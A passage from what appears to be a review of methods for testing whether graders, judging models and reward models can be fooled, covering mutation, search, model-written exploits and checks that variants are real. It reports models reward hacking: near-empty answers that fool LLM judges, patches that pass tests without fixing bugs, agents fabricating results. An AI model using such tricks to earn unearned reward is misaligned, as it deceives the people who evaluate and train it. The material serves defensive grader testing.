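The rates don't measure how often real graders go wrong, because Ray planted the bugs, the templates target those same bugs, and the tasks are tiny. The zeros should also be read with some caution. The tool-call and code sets contained no correct outputs, so a grader that rejected everything would have scored just as well. Ray also tested both graders on 20 programs written for tasks in the style of HumanEval, a well-known set of short coding problems. Both accepted the 4 correct programs, but the buggy grader also accepted all 16 wrong ones, which the strict grader rejected.

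Pairing a loose grader with a strict one carries over to real graders. When the loose grader accepts an output and the strict one rejects it, the tester has a specific case to investigate and usually a good idea of which check is missing. But the disagreement doesn't prove that the output belongs to the intended class. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a testbed with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, each with its own exploitable grader, plus one secure grader for comparison. In one training run, many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs, which the exploitable graders passed because their tests weren't thorough enough.

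Ray also replayed some of the outputs on three open-source checkers. *math-verify*, which compares mathematical answers, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten gave the right value in a sentence but did not mark it as the final answer. Whether this is a flaw depends on the task, since many teachers would accept "so the total is 42". Ray describes these cases as a mismatch with a stricter rule about what counts as an answer.

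A checker based on SymPy, a Python library for algebra, accepted all 40 correct answers and none of the 60 wrong ones. Math-verify also accepted all 40 correct answers, but it accepted ten wrong ones too. The SymPy checker's strictness therefore had no downside on this set, although Ray presents it as a trade-off because that checker accepted only 40 of the 100 outputs, compared with 50 for math-verify, and could parse only 76, compared with 90.

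The third checker, *jsonschema*, tests whether data has the right structure. It accepted none of 80 bad tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. Counting these as 80 successful rejections would tell a tester nothing about the checks the calls were meant to reach. Ray therefore recommends reporting how many outputs a checker could parse alongside how many it wrongly accepted.

### Mutating a run that already exists

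Mutation starts from a concrete run instead of a description. If the run is a recorded exploit, the tester keeps the parts the weakness depends on and edits the rest. In the Lean case, the tester keeps a false proof and the setting that skips the kernel.

Ray tested whether exploits survive this kind of rewriting by applying new transformations that changed the surface of the outputs but kept the underlying bug. The share of all outputs that the buggy grader accepted and the strict one rejected barely changed, going from 0.498 to 0.513 for mathematics, from 0.869 to 0.888 for tool calls and from 0.557 to 0.533 for code. A patch that looked for the wording of a recorded exploit would presumably have missed many of the rewritten exploits.

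The tester can also damage a correct solution to test a grader that nobody has yet exploited. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, did this to two real graders with no planted bugs. AppWorld is a benchmark where agents operate simulated everyday apps. In one of its tasks, the agent must send payment requests to three coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. Abrich took the correct run and repeated its last action, so one coworker got two requests. The grader passed the altered run because it matches requests to people without counting the requests.

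The duplicate request stretches the definition of an exploit, since the agent did what the user asked and then something extra. But the agent still earned reward for an outcome no user would want, and an audit that checks only for skipped work wouldn't find it.

Abrich repeated the last action in 48 AppWorld tasks, and the grader passed 39 of the edited runs. In 33 of those, a separate count of database writes detected no added change from the repeat. The other 6 were confirmed errors, all from two task designs. A common problem with mutation is that an edit that looks harmful may do nothing, in which case the grader is right to pass it. Software testers have the same problem with "equivalent mutants", altered programs that behave exactly like the original.

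Tests on WorkArena, a benchmark of browser tasks in business software, show that the choice of which details to vary can determine whether edited runs reveal a grader's flaw. Abrich's edit filled in a form field that the task hadn't mentioned. When the grader ran once, after the form was submitted, it passed all 36 edited runs. When it ran after every field, it caught every extra field that the agent filled in first. It also caught drop-down menus that came last, but it passed all 8 runs in which a text field or a link to another record came last. The grader relied on a warning flag stored in the web page, and submitting the form loaded a new page without the flag. A tester who always filled in the extra field first would have concluded that the grader was sound when run after every field.

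Abrich wrote the edits by hand after reading the graders' source code, so the counts partly reflect where Abrich chose to look. Du and colleagues instead used more than a hundred automatic rules, each of which rewrites a particular code pattern. They applied the rules to correct programs for graphics chips from KernelBench, a benchmark whose grader compares a program's output with a reference on a few random inputs. This produced 10,303 altered programs. They discarded those that didn't compile, did nothing new or were never shown to give a wrong result. The grader missed 16.9% of the remaining 7,384 faulty programs.

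The grader accepts errors smaller than a fixed tolerance, which is one of its weaknesses. In one task the correct outputs average about 2.5 millionths and the tolerance is a hundredth, so a program that returns only zeros passes every time. Mutation is well suited to finding such limits because the size of an edit is easy to control. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes changing a number in a reference output by between 0.5 and 10 times the tolerance, including 0.99 and 1.01 times, which puts test cases just inside and just outside the tolerance. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, likewise tests its grader with some edits that should invalidate a correct run and others that shouldn't.

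### Search that follows the grader's verdicts

A search program starts with a few cases, submits them to the grader, keeps those that the grader wrongly accepts, alters them and submits the results. It can work from the grader's verdicts without its source code, but it needs an independent way to tell wrongly accepted outputs from correct ones, or it may drift towards right answers. Ray used the strict graders for this.

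After one round of keeping and altering successful exploits, the share of outputs that the buggy grader accepted and the strict one rejected reached 1.000 in all three of Ray's task families. This is less dramatic than it sounds, partly because 80 of the 200 outputs in the main mathematics runs were correct answers, which capped the share there at 0.6. The adaptive round also began with outputs that already worked and that ordinary rewriting had barely affected. The result shows that feedback can quickly fill a suite with working exploits, but not that the search found a new kind of exploit.

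Ray also ran two programs that received only the buggy grader's reward. One kept and altered the templates that scored best, and the other used very simple reinforcement learning to adjust how often it chose each template. On mathematics, the first reached an average reward of 0.967, but the strict grader accepted only 15.4% of its outputs. The second reached 0.972, with 16.9% accepted. When the programs trained on the strict grader's reward, the gap between reward and strict acceptance disappeared. Neither program used a language model, so the experiment illustrates how reward hacking works but doesn't estimate how fast it would happen in real training.

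Picking templates and querying the grader without any learning also found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 mathematics trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials. This speed is probably due more to the pool of templates than to the search. If 87% of a pool are exploits, as in the main tool-call runs, two random picks will include at least one about 98% of the time.

A search tends to settle on whatever works first. *MAP-Elites* counters this by sorting cases into a grid and keeping the best one in each cell, even if it is much weaker than the best overall. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses it against models that score the steps of a written argument. Its grid crosses five kinds of edit, such as overwriting the result or adding an unjustified but confident conclusion, with five sizes. The search picks a case from one cell, changes the kind or size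 of its edit, confirms what the final answer now is, and runs the scoring model on the result. The new case replaces the one in its cell only if it gains more undeserved reward.

A language model can also make the changes. In Zhong and colleagues' hardening loop, for example, the attacking model's input includes its failed attempts so that it doesn't repeat them.

### Cases written by a language model

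Templates and edit rules can change a number or repeat an action, but they are poor at producing a new situation in which the same weakness appears. A language model can write one from a prose description of the class. The tester gives the model the description, the task and the required format, then checks the output, because the model may write a convincing variant that doesn't work.

Du and colleagues measured how much the description helps. They took 1,154 of the faulty graphics programs that KernelBench's grader had missed and compared ways of generating inputs to expose them:

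| What the generator had to work with | Faults exposed |
|---|---|
| nothing (random inputs) | 21.6% |
| a model told that the tests may miss subtle bugs | 42.9% |
| a model told the families of faults and the safe range for inputs | 61.0% |
| a model shown concrete faults from the set | 57.3% |

Du and colleagues report that the model given ten concrete faults tailored its inputs too closely to those ten, while information about the fault families also helped with the rest. This is encouraging for class-level testing, but the evidence is indirect because the model was writing inputs to catch faulty programs, not exploits to fool a grader. The model given the families also accumulated more sets of inputs per problem. Du and colleagues say this didn't change the ranking, but a lead of under four points over the concrete examples leaves some doubt. The much larger lead over the vague warning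 is more convincing, although the extra inputs inflate it too.

Two datasets, TRACE and HackBench, contain whole episodes of reward hacking that models wrote from a taxonomy. Both test *detectors* rather than graders. A detector is a model that reads a record of an agent's work and predicts whether the agent cheated.

In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) built TRACE, a benchmark based on 54 categories of cheating on coding tasks. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the name and description of a category. The agent looked online for one or two real incidents, chose a realistic setting and wrote a long conversation between a user and an assistant, including the assistant's tool outputs. The researchers told it to make the hack emerge gradually and not to have the user suggest it. The agent also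 wrote honest conversations on related themes, so that a detector couldn't do well by flagging everything.

After automatic checks, three software engineers reviewed the conversations and accepted about 81%. The finished set has 517 conversations, 249 of which contain no hack. About 39% of conversations contain more than one type of hack, which suggests that a model asked to write one class of hack often includes others. GPT-5.2, the best detector that Deshpande and colleagues tested, scored 45% when it judged conversations one at a time and 63% when it could compare several.

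Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, used synthetic hacks because they couldn't practically collect enough natural examples of every type of cheating on long machine-learning research tasks. In their early experiments, agents rarely cheated when the instructions explicitly prohibited it, and the hacks that did occur were of only a few types, such as making up results and reporting only the luckiest random seeds. Collecting enough natural examples of every type is impractical for an exploit library too.

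HackBench is built on a taxonomy of eight categories of hack. To make each synthetic record, the model GLM-5.2 took the record of a real research run and inserted commands that carried out one type of hack. It then edited the later terminal output to match, leaving the original commands and everything unrelated alone. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 checked that the inserted commands were really hacks and that the altered record was consistent, and people settled the cases where the two disagreed. HackBench combines 128 of these synthetic records with 41 natural ones. The median record has 264 commands, of which one is a hack. Claude Opus 5 was best at finding the hacks, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed hacks and false alarms) of 64.88 out of 100.

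Editing a real run has an advantage over inventing a conversation, because almost everything in the record is authentic and the builders know exactly which commands they added. But someone testing a grader can't use the synthetic cases in either dataset directly. A model wrote the tool output in TRACE and adjusted the terminal output in HackBench, so no grader ever scored those hacks. The tester would have to try each hack in a working environment and see whether it earned the reward.

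### Telling new mechanisms from new wording

Any of these generators can produce thousands of variants, but the total is a poor measure of how many different flaws they cover. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) illustrates the problem with 57,142 inputs that crashed a small program called *cxxfilt*. A popular fuzzing tool had treated nearly all of them as unique because they took different paths through the code. To count the actual bugs, the study built 812 later versions of the program, ran every input on each version and noted which change stopped the crash. All but about a hundred inputs, which it couldn't match to a fix, came from 9 bugs.

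The three most common bugs accounted for about 98% of the inputs. Fixing only those three would have made the test results look excellent while leaving six bugs in place. Two of those six had only 2 and 10 inputs, and no single run of the fuzzer found all nine bugs. Testers using a suite of exploits should therefore report the rejection rate for each class separately and restart the search several times.

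*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) lists three common ways to remove duplicate crashes: comparing the functions that were running when the program crashed, comparing the paths taken through the code, and tracing the data back to the cause. On *cxxfilt*, the first method did better than path comparison but still produced 595 groups for 9 bugs. About 16% of its groups also mixed inputs from different bugs, so discarding apparent duplicates can throw away the only example of a rare weakness.

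Grouping variants by the repair that stops them, as the *cxxfilt* study did, is probably the best method for graders. For the 42 example, the tester would make three copies of the original grader, add a different one of the three checks to each, and run every variant on all three. Variants with the same pattern of results probably share a mechanism. The four without a second marked answer or a near miss would form one group, however different their wording. It's important to add the checks separately. In Ray's sequence, each check came on top of the previous ones, so an output that either of two checks could have stopped counted only towards the earlier one.

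Du and colleagues built a much larger grid of this kind, recording which faulty programs each set of tests caught. It showed 643 faults that their own targeted inputs caught and every existing set of tests they compared missed. It also showed which improved tests caught the same faults and which caught new ones. Results by family are just as useful. KernelBench's grader missed 8.7% of the arithmetic faults but 78.6% of those involving numerical precision, so a suite with only arithmetic faults would have made it look quite good.

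Early on, there may be no repairs to group by. Until there are, the tester can record which check in the grader made the wrong decision and which broken condition allowed it. Counting how many grid cells the suite fills is easier, but it only helps if the grid describes the weaknesses and not just the variants.

Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, had a model write 90 test conversations for an airline's customer-service agent, covering every combination of 30 requirements and three kinds of scenario. Yadav then damaged the agent in seven different ways, and only one was detectable from the overall pass rate. One change deleted a rule from the airline's policy that no conversation in the suite tested. Another removed the agent's tool for cancelling bookings. The pass rate fell by 67 percentage points on the 12 conversations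 that involved cancellation, but by only 8 points across the suite, which was below Yadav's threshold for detection.

This was a small pilot with one run per conversation, and it tested whether a suite detects a damaged agent, not a weak grader, but the same arithmetic applies to graders. A suite that varies the programming language and the tone of the request can have tests in every cell that all exploit the same weakness. Yadav recommends scoring each cell separately and publishing what a suite covers, so that the average doesn't hide a missing class.

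## Checking that a generated variant is a real exploit

A model told to write exploits sometimes writes a correct solution instead, because a correct solution also passes the tests. In the audits of command-line tasks, a quarter of the passing runs were legitimate, although the instructions had asked for shortcuts. Other variants are incorrect but earn no reward, or earn it through a weakness the suite wasn't meant to test.

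### Three conditions and a test for each

Ray defines a wrongly rewarded output *c* with two functions. A(c) is 1 if the grader accepts the output, and T(c) is 1 if the output is truly correct. Class-level testing needs one more function, B, which is the same grader with only the suspected weakness removed. A variant belongs in the suite if

A(c) = 1, T(c) = 0 and B(c) = 0.

Testing A only requires submitting the variant to the original grader, but the submission can go wrong without anyone noticing. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports two such mistakes in the audit's own code. One script dropped any part of a patch that didn't fit the program and ran the tests on the rest. Another looked up exploits by position in a file that a later run had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 texts it retrieved were not the exploits that had passed. Neither script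 raised an error. A script that submits variants should stop if it can't apply one in full.

Running the grader with no submission also helps, as *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does in its audits of coding benchmarks. Any test that passes on the untouched project gives no evidence about the variant.

To test B, the tester repairs the suspected weakness, leaves everything else alone, and runs both the variant and a reference solution (a known correct answer):

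| Variant | Reference solution | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| rejected | accepted | the variant needs the suspected weakness |
| accepted | accepted | another weakness lets it through, or it is correct |
| either | rejected | the repair broke the grader, so the result shows nothing |

The near miss "42.01" from Ray's mathematics grader fails this test because the grader still accepts it after the marked-answer repair. Ray's tool-call grader shows how mixed an unsorted suite can be. Before one series of repairs, it accepted 437 of 500 wrong calls. Checking the tool's name stopped 63 of them, checking the values stopped 187 more, and checks for extra fields, duplicate fields and surrounding text together stopped the remaining 187. Labelling all 437 as "ignores the tool's name" would have mislabelled 374 of them.

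When a weakness is hard to remove, such as a container that the agent and the grader share, the tester can instead take the trick out of the variant and leave the wrong answer. If the grader still accepts the answer, the trick wasn't needed. Either test shows only that a weakness is necessary, so if an exploit relies on two weaknesses, the tester should check it against both.

### Judges of wrongness

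T is the difficult one, because nobody has a function that returns the truth. Testers have to use a substitute:

| Judge | Can call a correct output wrong if ... | Can miss a wrong output if ... |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter grader | it accepts too few formats | it shares the weakness |
| Reference solution on the same inputs | the task allows both behaviours | nobody tries the revealing input |
| Hidden tests | they require unstated details | they have the same gaps as the visible tests |
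| Language model | the task is ambiguous | the output looks plausible |
| Person | personal taste affects the verdict | the flaw shows only when the code runs |

A stricter grader is cheap to run and consistent, but Ray calls it only a working proxy for correctness. It can also be strict about the wrong things, and so can hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. At least 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a function name that the task never mentioned, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description left out. These rates don't apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI chose tasks the model often failed. But the cause is general. OpenAI explained in a later post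 that programmers write the tests in a code change to check that change, not every valid solution.

Running the variant and the reference solution on the same inputs gives firmer evidence, because it shows exactly where they differ. But a difference isn't necessarily a mistake. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, inspected 77 patches that had passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51 because the task description didn't specify the right behaviour. In one case, saving a chart crashed the program. Both the patch and the reference fixed the crash, but only the reference kept the chart's drawing surface available after reloading, and nobody had specified whether it should be.

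Yao and colleagues therefore combine the reference solution with the task description. A model writes tests for requirements that a submission may have missed, and a test counts only if it checks something the description requires, passes on the reference and fails on the submission. The reference is needed because a test might contain a wrong expectation, and the description is needed because a test might fail a submission for not copying the reference author's incidental choices. This method rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passing runs on five benchmarks.

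To save resources, the audit can instead reuse each test on every other run of the same task. This rejected 1,863 runs, but the full audit had rejected only 49% of them. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions. A test that exposes one variant therefore shouldn't be used to label the rest of its class without another check.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests, judging models and human review on 154 programming problems. Three partial solutions by Claude Code passed every test, including the hidden ones, because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly. A few honest solutions failed one hidden test each. The paper counts these as false alarms because it was studying cheating, but a tester who only needs to know whether an output is wrong would often agree with the hidden test, since a solution that misses an edge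 case is wrong.

The judging models did well on clear problems, where GPT-4.1 made no errors and GPT-5 made one. But on nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules, each of the seven judging models made three or four errors. Gabor and colleagues say many of these errors were arguable. People reviewed the solutions that some method had flagged but only spot-checked the rest, so the study can't fully count the wrong solutions that every method missed.

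Human reviewers are also inconsistent. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review code changes without knowing who had written them. The maintainers approved only about 68% of the 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The other 32% is not an error rate for correctness, because the maintainers were deciding whether to merge the code, which includes matters of style, and they didn't have their usual automated tests. A tester will probably get more consistent answers by showing a reviewer one input with two results and asking which the task allows.

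### Rajan's audit

Rajan compared model-written exploits with correct patches on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all from two Python projects. The attacking model, Claude Sonnet 4, was given the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct patch, with instructions not to reproduce that patch. It wrote 127 patches, and 25 of them passed the tests.

Rajan then compared each passing patch with the correct one in two stages. The first stage compares the text of the changed lines, ignoring spacing, comments and one trivial difference in how Python returns nothing. In the second stage, a model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks which of them the bug report describes. The script runs twice on the correct patch, to discard inputs with unstable results, and once on each passing patch. A passing patch that gives the same results as the correct one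 on every remaining input doesn't count as an exploit.

| Requirement | Patches left | Tasks left | Share of 49 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 25 | 14 | 28.6% |
| Text differs from the correct patch | 20 | 11 | 22.4% |
| Behaves differently on some input | 18 | 11 | 22.4% |
| A reader calls it a genuine hack | 11 | 8 | 16.3% |
| Behaves differently on an input in the bug report | 5 | 4 | 8.2% |

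Rajan's headline rate is 22.4%, but the table shows how much it depends on the judge that decides whether a patch is wrong. Seven of the 25 passing patches were correct fixes, even though the prompt forbade copying. Another seven were borderline. One of these correctly handled an empty list, the case in the bug report, but not other empty collections. A tester who wants clear-cut exploits would leave that patch out.

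With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, the rate rose to 57.8%, averaged over three runs, so any such rate depends on the attacker as well as the grader. Only 21.8% of tasks had a patch that behaved differently on an input from the bug report. Nobody read the 179 patches behind the higher figure, so it's less certain how many of them are wrong rather than just different.

Rajan also ran Sonnet 5.5 without showing it the correct patch. The rate fell to 32.0%, and 28 of the 91 passing patches (31%) matched the correct fix, compared with 6 of 141 (4%) when the model had seen it. The model named one matching patch "Copy right matrix (minimal true fix)". For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the real fix. The model may also have remembered some of the fixes from training, as Rajan acknowledges. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 could recite the correct patch for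 one of the audit's tasks from a short hint.

Checking whether models score higher on the supposedly exploitable tasks is a poor substitute for these comparisons. Across 134 public submissions, models passed the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit 28.6 percentage points more often than others of the same difficulty. Most of that gap arose because these were tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass at all. A modest effect remained when Rajan pooled three runs and allowed for this (p = 0.014). The check also produced a larger gap when the data included false exploits. The gap for the 14 tasks from the original audit was 14.1 points, and it fell to 7.6 once Rajan removed the three that had no real exploit.

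Rajan later applied similar checks to training data and newer benchmarks:

| Material | Checked | Wrong or exploitable |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith training runs | 873 | 60 (6.9%) |
| R2E-Gym training runs | 485 | 26 (5.4%) |
| Open-SWE-Traces training runs | 384 | 9 (2.3%) |
| SWE-bench Pro V2 tasks | 100 | 23 (23%) |
| DeepSWE 1.1 tasks | 112 | 9 (8.0%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 tasks | 62 | 2 (3.2%) |
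| Terminal-Bench-Science tasks | 67 | 1 (1.5%) |
| DeepSWE leaderboard passes | 1,344 | 12 (0.9%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard passes | 142 | 4 (2.8%) |

Models made all the final decisions here about whether a patch was wrong. In the SWE-smith data, 60.7% of patches behaved differently from the reference on some input and 19.4% on an input from the task description, but the reviewing model labelled only 6.9% as wrong. When a second model also reviewed the patches, 6.4% were labelled wrong by both models and 10.5% by at least one.

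Two careful checks of DeepSWE's passing runs gave very different results. Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of the runs, while Rajan confirmed 0.9% as wrong. In Rajan's sample, 40% of the patches differed from the reference on a stated requirement, which is close to Yao and colleagues' rejection rate. The two studies used different runs, but much of the gap probably comes from how they decided which differences count as errors. Rajan's 0.9% is a lower bound, because a patch counted as wrong only if three model reviews found it wrong.

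Rajan instead tested graders of scientific results by damaging the reference's own outputs, for example by rescaling them or adding noise. Five of 40 graders accepted clearly damaged outputs, though an attacking agent had earned nothing on any of the 61 tasks it finished. One of the five accepted a map with its values scaled by 1.34. A specialist has to decide whether that is wrong, because it depends on how much error the task's scientific method allows.

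### What correct solutions do to a suite

Suppose a tester puts 100 passing "exploits" into a suite without checking them, and 31 are correct fixes. The tester scores each grader by the share of the suite it rejects:

| Grader | Real exploits rejected (of 69) | Correct fixes rejected (of 31) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 69 | 0 | 69% |
| Misses some exploits | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| Misses more, rejects some correct work | 55 | 20 | 75% |
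| Rejects everything | 69 | 31 | 100% |

A perfect grader scores 69%. A grader can score higher only by rejecting correct work, so developers who keep the highest-scoring version will end up with one that does. A judging model trained on these labels would learn the same behavior more directly, because nearly a third of its examples of cheating would be good solutions, probably short, obvious ones.

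In one of Rajan's three runs, 10 of 25 passing patches were copies of the fix. The text comparison misses correct fixes that are written differently. The number of accidental fixes will vary, and tasks with long solutions should produce fewer.

Running the reference solution after each repair prevents some of the damage, because a grader that accepts the reference will also accept an exact copy of it. But this check doesn't protect correct solutions that work differently. In one hardening experiment by Zhong and colleagues, a repair blocked a legitimate way of loading code, and the check missed the problem because the reference solution didn't load code that way. It's safer to remove correct fixes from the generated variants before repairing the grader.

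The tests that models write to block exploits also need checking. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write such tests and ran them on the correct patches. Of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed. The faults Rajan examined were ordinary bugs, such as a wrong import path or a test that expected the opposite of the documented behaviour.

A judging model was little help in finding the good tests. It returned 92 verdicts that a test blocked its exploit, of which 61 could be checked by running the code. Thirty of those 61 were wrong, because 14 tests rejected the correct patch and 16 accepted both the correct patch and the exploit. Even after Rajan had screened out tests that failed on the correct patch, 16 of 42 verdicts were wrong. In the run without screening, the judge marked 7 of 8 exploitable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only 1. These numbers are small, but relying on the judge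 is an easy mistake to make. The first version of Rajan's paper did so and reported 9 of 11 tasks repaired.

### Clues that give synthetic cases away

A variant can meet all three conditions and still be a poor test if something irrelevant marks it as synthetic. This matters most for model judges and detectors, because they can pick up on length, tone or a phrase the generator overuses. A script that only compares numbers wouldn't be affected.

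Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write 1,035 examples of reasoning and answers to programming problems. The model used an exploit in 534 of them, considered one but decided against it in 247, and never mentioned one in 254. The 247 rejected exploits are a useful precaution because without them a detector could succeed by flagging any text that mentions an exploit. The researchers also varied the exploit, when it came up, and the reasons for using or rejecting it.

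Length still partly distinguished the hacking examples from the honest ones. The median hacking example had 805 words, compared with about 1,080 for the honest ones, even though the researchers had requested shorter honest examples because the model tended to exceed the requested length. Ustaomeroglu and Qu warn that any classifier of whole responses could exploit this difference. If the lengths vary about as much as the researchers requested, classifying by length alone would be correct about 62% of the time on an even mix, compared with 50% for guessing. That advantage is modest, but several such clues together could make a weak detector appear to work well.

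A tester can look for these clues by training a simple classifier on features that shouldn't matter, such as length, formatting and common words. If the classifier separates the exploits from the honest examples better than chance, the suite needs revising. One remedy is to pair each exploit with an honest solution to the same task and match their lengths. The tester can also keep some naturally occurring exploits out of the suite and test the finished grader on them, since they won't contain patterns introduced by the generator.

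## Generating variants for judging models and reward models

Ray's mathematics grader contains a line of code that takes the first number in the text. A tester can read that line, write down the false assumption behind it and replace it. A learned grader, whether a judging model that writes a verdict or a reward model that returns a single number, has no such line because its result comes from millions or billions of weights. Its weakness is a region of inputs that score too well, and testers can only find the edge of that region by trying inputs on both sides of it.

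Some of the earlier steps are harder with a learned grader. The false assumption is now a hypothesis, which variants can support or undermine but no source code can confirm. It is also harder to build B, the same grader with only the suspected weakness removed, because developers usually repair a learned grader by retraining it or changing its prompt, and both can change its verdicts on outputs unrelated to the weakness.

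The region can be very large. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) trained a model to attack a reward model using text that a fixed random mapping had turned into nonsense. At first, about 1% of the nonsense outscored reference answers written by GPT-5. By the end of training, all of it did, with an average reward of 43.8 against 17.5 for the references. A list of suspicious phrases wouldn't catch this text because it contains no phrases.

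### A judge that accepted empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started from a failed training run. The team was training a small model to answer questions, while a larger one, Qwen2.5-72B, judged each response by comparing it with a reference answer and replying yes or no. The small model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments). When the team then gave it 5,000 new questions, 94% of its responses were only a short heading announcing a thought process. The judge marked about 90% of these as correct.

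The researchers treated that heading as one member of a class instead of just banning it. The class covers responses that look like the start of an answer or are nearly empty, and they chose ten to test. Four were a blank space and three punctuation marks. The other six were two English opening phrases and the word for "solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None of the ten contains an answer, so nobody had to check whether the judge was right to accept them.

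To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each. These sentences usually restate what the problem asks for, so they labelled every one as incorrect. (A first sentence that already gave the answer would be mislabelled, but that should be rare.) They added these to 160,000 ordinary examples from an earlier project and trained two judges, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They made sure that none of the ten test phrases was in the training data.

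The table gives the share of empty responses that each judge accepted, over five sets of questions:

| Judge | Average | Worst phrase and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on the 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
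| Qwen2.5-7B trained on all 180,000 | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on all 180,000 | 0.8% | 5.4% |

The repaired 7B judge is much better than the model it started from, but the 20,000 negative examples account for only part of the improvement. The earlier project's judge, trained without them, already had an acceptance rate of 1.1%, helped by ordinary training and probably by a stricter prompt. On four of the five datasets it accepted 0.1% or less, which left almost no room for improvement. The negatives made a visible difference only on the fifth, NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions from many fields, where the rate fell from 5.2% to 0.7%.

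The larger repaired judge also had its worst results on NaturalReasoning, where it still accepted seven of the ten phrases between 3.9% and 5.4% of the time, including all four blank or punctuation-only responses. The only phrase it never accepted was a full English sentence, the one most like the negative examples. No 32B judge was trained without the negatives, so how much they helped at that size is unknown. A model that can often answer correctly may not learn to exploit a 5% chance of reward for writing nothing, but on very hard questions that could be the only reward available.

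The repair didn't make the judges noticeably harsher on real answers. On 500 responses, the 7B judge agreed with human markers about as well as the version without the negatives did (0.90 against 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Zhao and colleagues also tried removing the question from the judge's prompt. They had noticed that Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes ignored the response, solved the problem itself and compared its own answer with the reference, and they suspected that other large judges did the same. Without the question, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 87.6% to zero. On NaturalReasoning it only fell from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the same empty responses may succeed for different reasons on different questions. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five verdicts lowered the average acceptance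 rate for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### Which class the repair closed

The negative examples were all opening sentences of solutions, written by one model. The test phrases were more varied, but there were only ten. Zhao and colleagues generated more by searching 1.5 million short texts for ones similar to their English phrases. The six they tried fooled GPT-4o on 5% to 26% of questions on average, depending on the dataset, but they didn't report trying these on the repaired judges.

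Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, did test a repaired judge with other kinds of content. They used an automated search to find short strings that make a judge accept a response and that a model might plausibly write during training. Some strings contain formatting markers from chat software, some refer to the reference answer, and some state a verdict. Each string replaced the whole response, so there was no solution to mark. The original ten phrases fooled the repaired judge on at most 0.02% of questions in any dataset. The new strings fooled it on 2.3% of questions from AIME (a mathematics competition), 9.6% from MATH (school competition problems) and 8.9% from GSM8K.

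These rates can't be compared with the averages in the table, because a question counts if any string in a large pool works on it. They may also understate the problem, because the strings came from attacks on other models, not on this judge. Still, they are fairly good evidence that the repair nearly closed the class "opening line with no solution", at least for the 7B judge, but left the broader class "response with no solution" open. When Li, Wu and Liu instead added the strings to the end of a wrong solution, the repaired judge never accepted one. The same test fooled Omni-Judge, another specialised judge, 58.1% of the time.

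All the judges in Zhao and colleagues' table were in use by 2025. Somewhat newer open models did no better in *AdvJudge-Zero*, where at least one of the original ten phrases fooled Qwen3-30B on 79% to 98% of questions, depending on the dataset, and Llama 3.3 70B on 33% to 99%. Neither study tested the frontier models of late 2026, so how often these phrases fool them is unknown.

Generated strings need checking here too. When the search ran on Omni-Judge itself, it produced 526 strings that the judge accepted, but 491 of them contained the correct answer, so the judge was right to accept them. The other 35 were real exploits, and each worked on a single question.

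The most useful result for class-level testing comes from retraining Omni-Judge. Li, Wu and Liu sorted their strings into nine classes by mechanism and compared several ways of choosing training examples. They then tested each version on 572 strings found on other families of models:

| Strings used to retrain Omni-Judge | Questions on which a new string still worked |
|---|---|
| none | 30.4% |
| drawn from the pool without regard to mechanism | 32.3% |
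| Zhao and colleagues' ten phrases | 15% |
| drawn evenly from the nine mechanisms | 10.0% |

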